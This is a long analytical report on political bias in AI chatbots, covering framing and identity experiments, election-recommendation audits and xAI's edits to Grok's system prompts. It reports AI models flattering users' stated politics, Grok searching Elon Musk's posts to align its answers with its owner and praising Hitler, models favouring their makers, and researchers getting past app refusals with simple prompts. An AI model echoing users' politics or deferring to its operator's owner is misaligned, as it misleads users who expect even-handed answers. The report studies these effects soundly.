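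The three views differ most on the war example, but how much they differ depends on which war the user means. If the user asks about Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939, siding with Poland is a good answer on any of the three views, because the question is not seriously contested. On the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, informed people disagree about history, law and the weight of competing claims. A model that set the framing aside and considered that question honestly might conclude that several answers are reasonable. It would then write much the same thing as a model that gives no verdicts. The two positions differ mainly when the public disagrees about a moral question and the model thinks it knows the right answer.

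They hardly differ on the minimum wage. A model can decline to judge values and still report estimates, so they disagree only about whether a user who wants a one-word answer should get a sentence.

The override position differs from the other two on the essay, because they treat it as a task and not a statement of belief. The evidence matters only if the assigned side depends on a false factual claim. A model can argue for a wealth tax without saying anything untrue, but an essay arguing that the 2020 election was stolen would have to misstate the evidence.

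All three positions would have a model correct the presupposition that the 2020 US election was stolen, but they need the epistemic criterion to do it. Under the behavioural criterion the question is open, because millions of Americans believe the claim. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose work the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, separates disputes among experts, such as the one over the minimum wage, from disputes between experts and the public. The 2020 election is a dispute between experts and part of the public. Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits, and a hand count in Georgia confirmed the result there. However, a model should not object to the word "stolen" automatically, because the word has far better support when applied to Belarus's presidential election of the same year.

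How the model should answer the research form depends on what the researcher is measuring. If the form sorts other people's survey replies, the model's politics are irrelevant and it should pick a category. If the form asks for the model's own preference, an explanation will break the software, and a letter may record a preference the model does not have. The main argument for giving no verdict is that a model could sway a very large public, but that argument is weak when the only reader is a researcher. Picking a letter therefore seems reasonable, provided the researcher repeats the question with the options swapped and does not report one answer as the model's conviction.

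The socialist's request is easier than it looks because the user has supplied the value premise. The model only has to establish the facts and infer which policy would best serve those values. It can do that without being a socialist, just as it can tell a vegetarian what to order. It may have to ask which socialist values the user means, since some socialists want public ownership above all and others want higher wages. The user's values should not change the facts. If the best estimate is that a wage rise eliminated 2% of jobs, the model should give that figure to both a socialist and a conservative.

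### Disagreements that evidence can narrow

The positions disagree partly about values. No experiment can show how much a user's freedom to choose the question should matter relative to the accuracy of the answer. But each position also relies on testable claims about how models and people behave.

The case for setting a user's framing aside depends on the framing distorting the model's answers. The case is weak if a one-word limit only shortens what the model would have written anyway. It is much stronger if the limit turns "probably slightly" into a confident "no", or if a user's declared identity changes a reported job loss from 3% to nothing. A tester can check for this by asking about the same wage law with and without the framing and comparing the factual claims.

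Whoever overrides a user's framing must also have something better to replace it with. The override is useful to users if the model's answers without that framing follow the evidence and stay much the same whoever deploys the model, but not if they follow the operator's opinions. Comparing one model's answers under different system prompts would help show which is happening.

The no-verdict position relies most on claims about persuasion. If people read a model's opinion of the wage law and keep their own, withholding that opinion mostly just inconveniences them. But if even a brief verdict changes many people's views, and the change lasts for weeks, an operator has good reason for restraint, and a user who only wanted a quick answer has reason to be careful about asking for one.

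## How wording, identity and forced choices change a model's answers

### One topic in five slants

The simplest way to test whether a framing distorts a model's answers is to ask about one topic in several ways and compare the replies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral version on the US border was about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version began "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one was about why the country was funding "racist border militarization". About a fifth of the questions were requests for an opinion, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

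A grader model then scored the answers of four OpenAI models from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. It penalised a model for presenting political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully than the other, amplifying the user's slant ("escalation"), refusing without a valid reason, or "invalidating" the user.

OpenAI counts some ways of resisting a user's framing as bias. One is invalidation, which means dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond any disagreement about facts, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes. Suppose a user writes that the country is being invaded and asks why the army isn't at the border. A model that starts talking about "the invasion" loses points for escalation, and a model that scolds the user for the word loses points for invalidation. A model can still report how many people cross the border and explain what the law allows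 soldiers to do there. A one-sided answer, such as a debate speech, doesn't count as bias if the user requested it.

This standard seems sensible for tone, but it is hard to apply to a word like "invaded", which is partly a factual claim. A model that explains why migration differs from a military attack is disagreeing about facts, and the user may still feel dismissed.

OpenAI found little or no bias in its models' answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in their answers to charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers most. Among the older models, the worst-case bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. When the models showed bias, they usually gave personal opinions, covered one side more than the other, or amplified the user's slant. They rarely dismissed the user's view or refused to answer.

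GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the four models tested, so it graded its own answers. OpenAI left out web search and tested mainly in American English. *Defining and evaluating political bias* also has no measure of accuracy, as *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out. A model could give the same wrong figure for border crossings in all five versions and still get a good score.

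OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political (an invented figure), the rate among those could be nearly 1%.

### Loaded words and loaded premises

OpenAI's five versions differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) separated a question's vocabulary from its premises. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and three were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

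In the vocabulary test, the researchers wrote two versions of each question that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The ten models answered either on a five-point multiple-choice scale or in free text. Three of them then scored the free-text answers, including their own, on the same scale. The researchers labeled one side of each issue "pro" and calculated the effect of framing as the average score under pro-side wording minus the average score under anti-side wording. A model unaffected by the wording would have an effect of zero.

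All ten models moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by an average of 0.74 points. The shift was largest for Gaza and gun control, at more than a point each, and smallest for immigration, at 0.28. Sometimes the change of vocabulary made a model switch sides.

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Question pairs on which the model switched sides, multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
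| The same, free text | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Both formats together | 16.9% | 4.2% |

The three closed models differed widely in multiple choice, which their average doesn't show. When the models had to choose a number, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides on 20.9% of the pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on 0.9% at most. In free text, Luna's rate must have been below 4%, since the three models together averaged 1.2%. Luna may have switched less often there partly because a balanced paragraph has no side to switch from.

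Vocabulary had a stronger effect in multiple choice than in free text for nine of the ten models, which is good evidence that a restrictive format can distort an answer. But the two formats are different tasks, so the comparison does not prove that the format alone made the difference. The free-text figure for the open-weight models also ranges from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge.

The second test varied the premise in each question. One version of an immigration question might mention pressure on public services, and the other economic growth. The average shift was larger, at 1.14 points, and this time free text increased the shift for eight of the ten models. Mistral Large moved by 2.21 points in free text. A model that ignores a one-word limit and writes several paragraphs therefore has more room to explain itself, but also to build on a bad premise.

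The premise results are harder to interpret than they look, because the two versions were separate statements that a consistent person could accept together. Someone who agrees that immigration helps the economy scores 4 out of 5. If the same person also agrees that it puts pressure on hospitals, the reverse-coded answer counts as 2. The two scores differ by more than the average effect in the study, even though the person has not changed their mind. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the result as a difference in "politically oriented agreement". The vocabulary test is less affected by this problem, although "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented migrant" also describe a person differently.

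### False claims about elections

A plainly false premise should be easier to handle, and current models mostly do handle it. In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, asked six chatbots leading questions about American elections for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). They wrote five questions for each of ten states, based on recurring false or misleading claims about matters such as noncitizen voting, voting machines and drop boxes. Each model answered all 50 in English and again in Spanish.

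The models refuted the claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones. They affirmed it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the rest were ambiguous, and most of those came from two models, Meta's Muse Spark (22% of its English answers) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (18%). Mistral-7B did much worse in the German experiment by Sieker and colleagues, where it rejected 2% of false premises, though the two tests used very different questions.

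The models did worse when a claim was less specific. On a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other voters' ballots) in North Carolina, only Grok refuted the claim. The other models' caution may have been reasonable, though the coding treats their ambiguity as a weakness. In 2019 North Carolina's election board ordered a new congressional election after an operative ran an illegal scheme to collect absentee ballots, so a blanket denial would have been wrong.

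A high refutation rate is reassuring only if the model does not also object to true premises, and the test did not measure this. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once, with no earlier conversation and mostly outside the companies' own apps. They also chose well-known controversies that fact-checkers have covered at length, and call the results "an encouraging best-case scenario". Another model coded the answers. Analysts checked 5% of them and judged the coding to be between 92% and 100% accurate.

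The same chatbots were less reliable when nobody was trying to mislead them, giving accurate and complete answers to only 71% of plain English questions about how to vote. For example, all six told Pennsylvania voters in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A model can therefore be right to reject a user's premise and still give incorrect information when correcting it.

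### The same question from a different person

A user can also influence an answer without slanting the question. In a third test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the survey questions fixed and added one of 2,700 short user biographies, which varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. This measures sycophancy fairly directly because only the biography changes.

Stated ideology had by far the largest effect, while race, gender, age and education barely mattered. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.83 to 1.48 points among the open-weight models, 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. This comparison excludes Gemini because it gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biographies, and its failures to answer were more common with conservatives than with liberals.

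Researchers usually trace sycophancy to training models on human preferences. As Timoneda describes it, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. The developer trains a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted scores. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree, even if nobody intends it. But Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could not connect the differences between their models to any particular training method, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed for these results.

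An audit by Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), which Timoneda discusses, also kept survey questions fixed while the prompt stated the user's identity. The models moved further for conservatives than for liberals, which reduced their usual liberal lean. This could happen even if the models were no more inclined to please conservatives. Suppose a model starts at 3 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 and answers each user with the midpoint between its position and theirs. A liberal at 1 gets a 2, and a conservative at 9 gets a 6. The model follows the same rule for both users, but it moves three times as far for the conservative because it started further from the conservative's position.

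The direction of this asymmetry differs between studies. In *Framing the Narrative*, pro-side wording and premises moved answers by 0.74 points from the neutral baseline, while anti-side ones moved them by only 0.23. Liberal biographies also pulled answers towards the pro side. OpenAI likewise found that charged liberal questions had the strongest pull. A company that tested its model only with stated identities might therefore correct for the wrong bias.

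Few people give a chatbot their biography before asking a question, so Timoneda tried to come closer to ordinary use with 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user's politics came up in small talk. The user then asked the main question, pressed twice for a direct answer, and finally asked the model to guess their ideology. The study tested six models on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda counts a reply that takes no position as a refusal, so a model that followed the no-verdict position would be recorded as refusing everyone.

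On abortion the models behaved very differently:

- GPT-5.5 answered most users and moved towards each one's view.
- Google's Gemma 4 refused nearly everybody.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it did not move towards their views.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

Average scores would hide much of this. A model that gives liberals 9 out of 10 and conservatives 1 has the same average as a model that gives everyone 5. Users cannot see the difference either, because a liberal who gets a balanced reply from Claude cannot know that a conservative sometimes gets an opinion.

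All six models agreed with users about pizza, so their restraint on abortion is a policy rather than an inability to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of them gave the same answer whoever asked, while Grok moved the most towards climate sceptics. Grok was also the only model that, after a conversation about abortion, adjusted its answer on gun control, which the user had not mentioned.

The result also depends on the model version. On abortion, Grok 3 had accommodated both sides, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. This change is not evidence about the effect of the July 2025 line on user framing. By then the line no longer appeared in the known copies of Grok's prompt, and Timoneda tested the model through its API, where the consumer prompt may not apply.

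Some real users press harder than scripted users who press twice. Timoneda cites work by Nogueira and colleagues (2026) in which sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

### Memory in real accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, studied real users and their chat histories. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT's memory can include things the user never asked it to remember.

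Two models from different companies rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without knowing which answers had used memory. Some of the difference between memory-on and memory-off answers is due to chance. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers subtracted the average gap in slant between answers with the same setting from the average gap between answers with different settings.

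Memory widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Sources and tone stayed much the same, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both times with memory on.

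These effects are small, far below those Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found when they stated a user's ideology outright. The two scales measure different things, but it makes sense that a few remarks in old chats would matter less than "this user is a conservative" directly above the question. The analysis of old chats is preliminary, and the researchers who did it warn that the numbers may change.

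An average can also hide large shifts in individual answers. A Democrat in Michigan who said they cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3. In Ohio, a Republican who cared most about drug prices got an answer that favoured the Democrats with memory off (−1.5) and a balanced one with memory on (0). Both answers moved towards the user's party, but the first became more slanted and the second less. If the aim is an even-handed answer, movement towards the user is a problem only when it takes the answer away from the balance of the evidence.

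xAI's 2025 line would not have helped with any of this, because none of these users forced anything. A model also can't easily announce that it is setting aside a framing that consists of old conversations, because nothing in the present one signals that they are at work. The operator has to find such effects by testing, with the same question from many different accounts.

### From the Political Compass to real ballots

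Researchers used forced choices long before anyone objected to them. Many early studies of political bias gave models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and no neutral option. A model that replied "As an AI, I have no opinions" could not be scored, so researchers added instructions requiring it to choose an answer.

Röttger and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in "Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?". They found that models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and different answers again when they could respond at length. The method of forcing a choice also affected the answers, and paraphrasing a statement could change them. The models are now old, but the criticism still applies to any test that reports one forced answer as a model's opinion.

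A model's apparent political lean also depends on the subject of the question. *Invisible coalition partner* (Barmettler, 2026) replicated the familiar centre-left result on abstract questionnaires, but the lean did not carry over when models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok and Mistral voted no on 83% to 94% of them, whichever side had proposed the change. Someone who looked only at proposals from the left would have thought these models were conservative. Mistral approved 17% of the proposals when asked in German and 82% when asked in Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, a difference that can hardly reflect a political conviction.

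### Convovo's 479 races

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 real congressional and governors' races, three times per race. The question named only the race and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Both models could search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) took the exact counts from Convovo's public data, and the rest of this table is derived from them.

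| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else, such as an independent | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT named the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok named the Republican 92% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 22% of GPT's answers and 26% of Grok's. Across all answers, GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok named a Republican 66% of the time. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

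Neither model was simply predicting the winner. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. But Grok sometimes chose against a Republican involved in a scandal, such as one over sexual harassment.

The models also searched for different information. GPT tended to search for the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and sometimes looked up only the Democrat. Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and was more likely to search for both candidates. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to support a preference they already had.

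To test this, Parikh turned off search and gave the models the candidates' names in 30 of the races. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and refused in the other five races. Grok refused in 27 races and chose a Democrat in the other three. A later run, also without search, covered all 479 races three times each and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43.

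Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", meaning that training put it there, and that Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. The conclusion about GPT is well supported, because a preference that persists without search can't come from search results. The conclusion about Grok is less secure, because these runs removed search and added the candidates' names at the same time, and either change could have led Grok to refuse. Grok may also have kept its preference and only refused to state it.

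Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of input, or several hundred words, that the researchers had not written and could neither see nor remove. Parikh called these potentially hidden instructions. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh also thought Grok's displayed reasoning suggested it was being given guidance on which positions were desirable. The extra text might instead be a technical description of the search tool. Nobody outside the company can tell, so the study measured Grok together with some unknown text.

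OpenAI replied that the researchers had tested a developer interface with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that this does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, did not comment in time for the original news report. OpenAI's objection is partly right. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer Convovo's question, and the Princeton audit found almost no open recommendations in real ChatGPT accounts. But other businesses build products on the developer interface, and their users get the answers the model gives there. Parikh also got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

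### Whether a forced answer reveals a lean or creates one

GPT-6.1 Sol's answers seem to mostly reflect a lean it already had. They pointed the same way across hundreds of races, even without search. Language models' unforced answers also show signs of a lean. Americans who rated such answers from 24 models for the Stanford Graduate School of Business saw nearly all of the models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions.

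The 97% shows how often the model favours one party, not how strongly. A model that always rated the Democrat very slightly better, by 51 to 49, would name the Democrat in all 479 races if it had to pick one candidate in each. A model that considered every Republican a disaster would produce the same list.

The answer to "Who should I vote for?" also depends on what the voter cares about, which Convovo's imaginary voter never said. A model that can't request that information has to fill in the priorities itself, and GPT's searches about healthcare and Grok's about immigration suggest which ones each model used. Many people vote for the same party in every race, but they are applying their own values, while the model applied its values to someone else's vote. The forced choice did create a recommendation that neither company's app would normally give.

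The evidence on Grok is inconclusive. Its Republican picks appeared when it had search and no list of candidates, and most became refusals when it had a list and no search. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall's study of Japan's February 2026 general election, shows how much search can matter. They gave invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to profiles with left-wing views. According to Stanford APARC, the researchers attribute this to the information the models could reach online, so the models' own politics may have had little to do with it.

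A cleaner test would keep the model, the search and the list of candidates the same, and remove only the sentence that forbids hedging. Convovo's reported runs did not include this comparison, so we can't say how much of either model's record depends on that sentence.

This evidence supports letting a model override a forced choice more than it supports having the model then reach its own conclusion, as xAI wanted Grok to do. If GPT-6.1 Sol ignored the demand for one name and reached its own conclusion at length, it would probably still prefer the Democrat. The user would benefit from seeing its reasons and some indication of how close the choice was, but the lean would be the same. Dropping the format helps more on questions where a model has no stable view, such as the pairs on which GPT-6 Luna switched sides when the vocabulary changed, because the model can avoid reporting an opinion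 that different wording would have reversed.

A model could instead ask the user what matters to them and apply the answer. That would supply the priorities missing from Convovo's question, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a Danish experiment in which chatbots received the policy views of fictitious voters and recommended parties to them. The recommendations clustered around a few parties, including the far-left Red–Green Alliance and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never ranked the Conservatives or Venstre, one of the country's largest parties, first for any voter. A model that knows a voter's priorities would therefore do better to set out where each candidate stands on them and let the voter choose.

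## Whether the operator's views replace the user's

Critics of override suspect that when a model sets aside a user's framing, such as a one-word limit or an assigned side, it substitutes the operator's politics. Grok is the best case for testing this because xAI published many of its instructions and Elon Musk publicly complained about particular answers.

### Grok's instructions from February to July 2025

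In February 2025, users who read Grok's system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out. If his account is right, one employee could change what Grok accepted as evidence about the company's owner. The instruction could affect users regardless of how they framed their questions.

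In May, another employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea publicly until xAI disabled the line. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI responded to both incidents by publishing its prompts on GitHub.

The next changes followed complaints from Musk. In June, Grok said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Soon afterwards, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users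 accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. A rule about which sources to distrust can change a model's political conclusions even if, like these instructions, it doesn't mention a party.

When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WUSF, 2025).

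On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports that xAI apologised and blamed a change it called "independent of the underlying language model". Willison (2025) quotes a fuller explanation from Grok's account, which identified three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI found that together these instructions made Grok reinforce "any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech earlier in the thread.

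The worst episode in Grok's record doesn't clearly support the charge that overriding a user's framing replaces the user's views with the operator's. The operator's instructions were at fault, but partly because they made Grok defer too much to users. PolitiFact reports that when someone on X asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and stripping them of their rights. A model that was free to set a provocation aside might have done better. xAI's line on user framing appeared five days later and may have been a reaction to this episode.

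### The search for Musk's opinion

Grok 4 came out the same week. Before it gave Willison the one-word answer "Israel", it searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Its displayed reasoning began with a statement that it had no personal opinions and that searching might help. It then looked at Musk's views "to see if they guide the answer". In the run that ended in "Palestine", it searched for its own earlier statements instead.

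Grok also searched for Musk's views on other topics. The news agency AFP saw it do so when Grok was asked whether humans should colonise Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users found similar searches on abortion and immigration, but not on the best type of mango.

Nothing in the known prompt instructed Grok to do this. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked to Musk's views when it needed an opinion. xAI similarly explained that, when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". In a comment in the prompt, xAI wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working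 on a fix to the model itself. By 15 July, xAI had added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

An operator can consistently order a model to be independent of the operator, as newspaper owners have done with their editors. But the instruction can only stop Grok from consulting opinions that Musk or xAI have stated. It does not remove a preference that Grok acquired in training, and Grok may not be able to tell such a preference from the result of its own analysis. Willison found that xAI, in a separate edit, told Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values" on questions about its identity and preferences, although xAI had trained those values.

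The answer "Israel" obeyed the user's one-word limit but still reflected Musk's views. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ignored the limit and produced a table with columns for pro-Israel arguments, pro-Palestine arguments and "Balanced/Substantiated Reality". The supposedly balanced column was still closer to Israel's side in all four rows. On civilian deaths, it described the losses on both sides as tragic but made worse by Hamas, and described Israel's strikes as aimed at minimising harm. The table did let readers see the opposing arguments and check the sources, unlike the one-word answer. This was one run, but it is a good example of an override that improved the answer without making it impartial.

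### One set of questions under successive prompts

Anecdotes like these could be unrepresentative, so the New York Times ran a more systematic test. Its reporters used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. If only the prompt changes, a consistent change in the answers must come from the prompt.

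By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved the answers to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes. Out of 41 questions, that is at least 21 to the right and about 14 to the left.

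One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the July prompt, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. However, an update just after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed it within days, as heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports.

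The Times's results are strong evidence that an operator can change a model's politics by rewriting a few sentences. They also suggest that the operator cannot control the change precisely, since the model's answers on abortion moved left, which Musk had not asked for. The results are not evidence about the line on user framing, because the reported comparison ends on 11 July, before the line appeared.

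The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", the business version without xAI's editorial instructions, and found that it was much more neutral and answered much like ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. That reasonably explains the difference between the two versions, but a model that resembles ChatGPT may still have a slant, as later tests of OpenAI's models suggest.

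### Three routes for a view to get in

The Grok record contains three different ways for an operator's view to reach an answer. They call for different checks and different repairs.

| Route | Example from Grok | How to detect it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | The February line on Musk and Trump | Read the prompt, or compare answers with and without it | Delete the instruction |
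| The model's inference about its maker | Searching for Musk's posts | Tell the model that another company made it, and compare | Forbid the inference, or retrain |
| Training and search sources | A lean that remains without any political instruction | Test without a system prompt, with search on and off | Retrain, or change how the model searches |

Search can bring an operator's influence into a model's answers even if nobody intends it. Posts from X, which Musk owns, appeared in 41% of Grok's answers in Convovo's election study, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

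### How strongly instructions steer

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the Times. The researchers asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom while trying to push their answers to the left or the right. They first used the system prompt to give the model the role of a left-wing or right-wing political consultant, then added a list of positions on nine topics, such as gun control and the death penalty. Most models' answers hardly changed. The researchers had more success when they left the system prompt alone and put four political questions, already answered from the left or the right, into the user's message. The shift grew as they increased the number of examples from one to nine.

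The comparison changed two things at once, because the system prompts described a political position while the user messages demonstrated one with worked examples. Examples may be more effective than descriptions wherever they appear, so the result may not mean that operators have less influence than users. If operators of deployed models did have less influence, the objection to override would be much weaker.

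When the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models shifted further than before but in the wrong direction. This raises another doubt, because a model that merely said "yes" more often after one set of examples would produce the same pattern without having adopted any ideology. Only GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small open model Gemma 2 kept moving in the expected direction, and those three had also responded to the system prompts. Many of the others were small models from 2024 or earlier. For newer models, then, the study is compatible with what the Times found.

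Operators can also use instructions to reduce a model's slant. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), from Sean Westwood's Polarization Research Lab, reports that simply asking models to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

### What a model infers about its maker

Grok's searches for Musk were an extreme case of a model favoring its own company, and researchers have found milder ones. In one experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were. The models then preferred the company that matched the identity they had been given, so a false identity reversed the preference. Their ratings of chief executives shifted in the same way, although fame also mattered, and Google's Sundar Pichai received the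 highest ratings overall.

Grok's prompt opened by telling the model that it was "Grok 4 built by xAI". That statement alone may be enough to make a model favour the company. But favouring a company is very different from adopting its owner's position on Gaza, and most models seem not to do that.

Models differ even in how much they favour the company that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how models respond to news stories about their own maker and about other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means entirely favourable to the maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post tagged with one of several AI companies, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence. Two GPT-5 models gave the same estimate when the tag was OpenAI as when it was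 another company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when the tag was Google. An operator that tells its model who made it should therefore test for favouritism, but critics shouldn't assume that they will find it.

### The lean that training leaves

Training probably matters most for the general charge, because it affects answers even when the operator writes no political instructions and the model's reasoning never refers to its maker. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for these effects without asking political questions. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, with requests as plain as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a fresh conversation, the same model then rated how positively its description portrayed the person. Because the requests imposed no framing, any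 attitude in the descriptions came from something other than the user.

American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language of the question and the region of the developer affected the answers, which suggests that developers' choices matter, not only the text available in each language.

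The title is stronger than the results for individual companies. Google's model was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and self-reliance. This difference fits the two companies' reputations, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled xAI's, and few people would say those three companies had the same politics. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

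In June 2026, the Washington Post put more than two dozen questions about American politics to six newer models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

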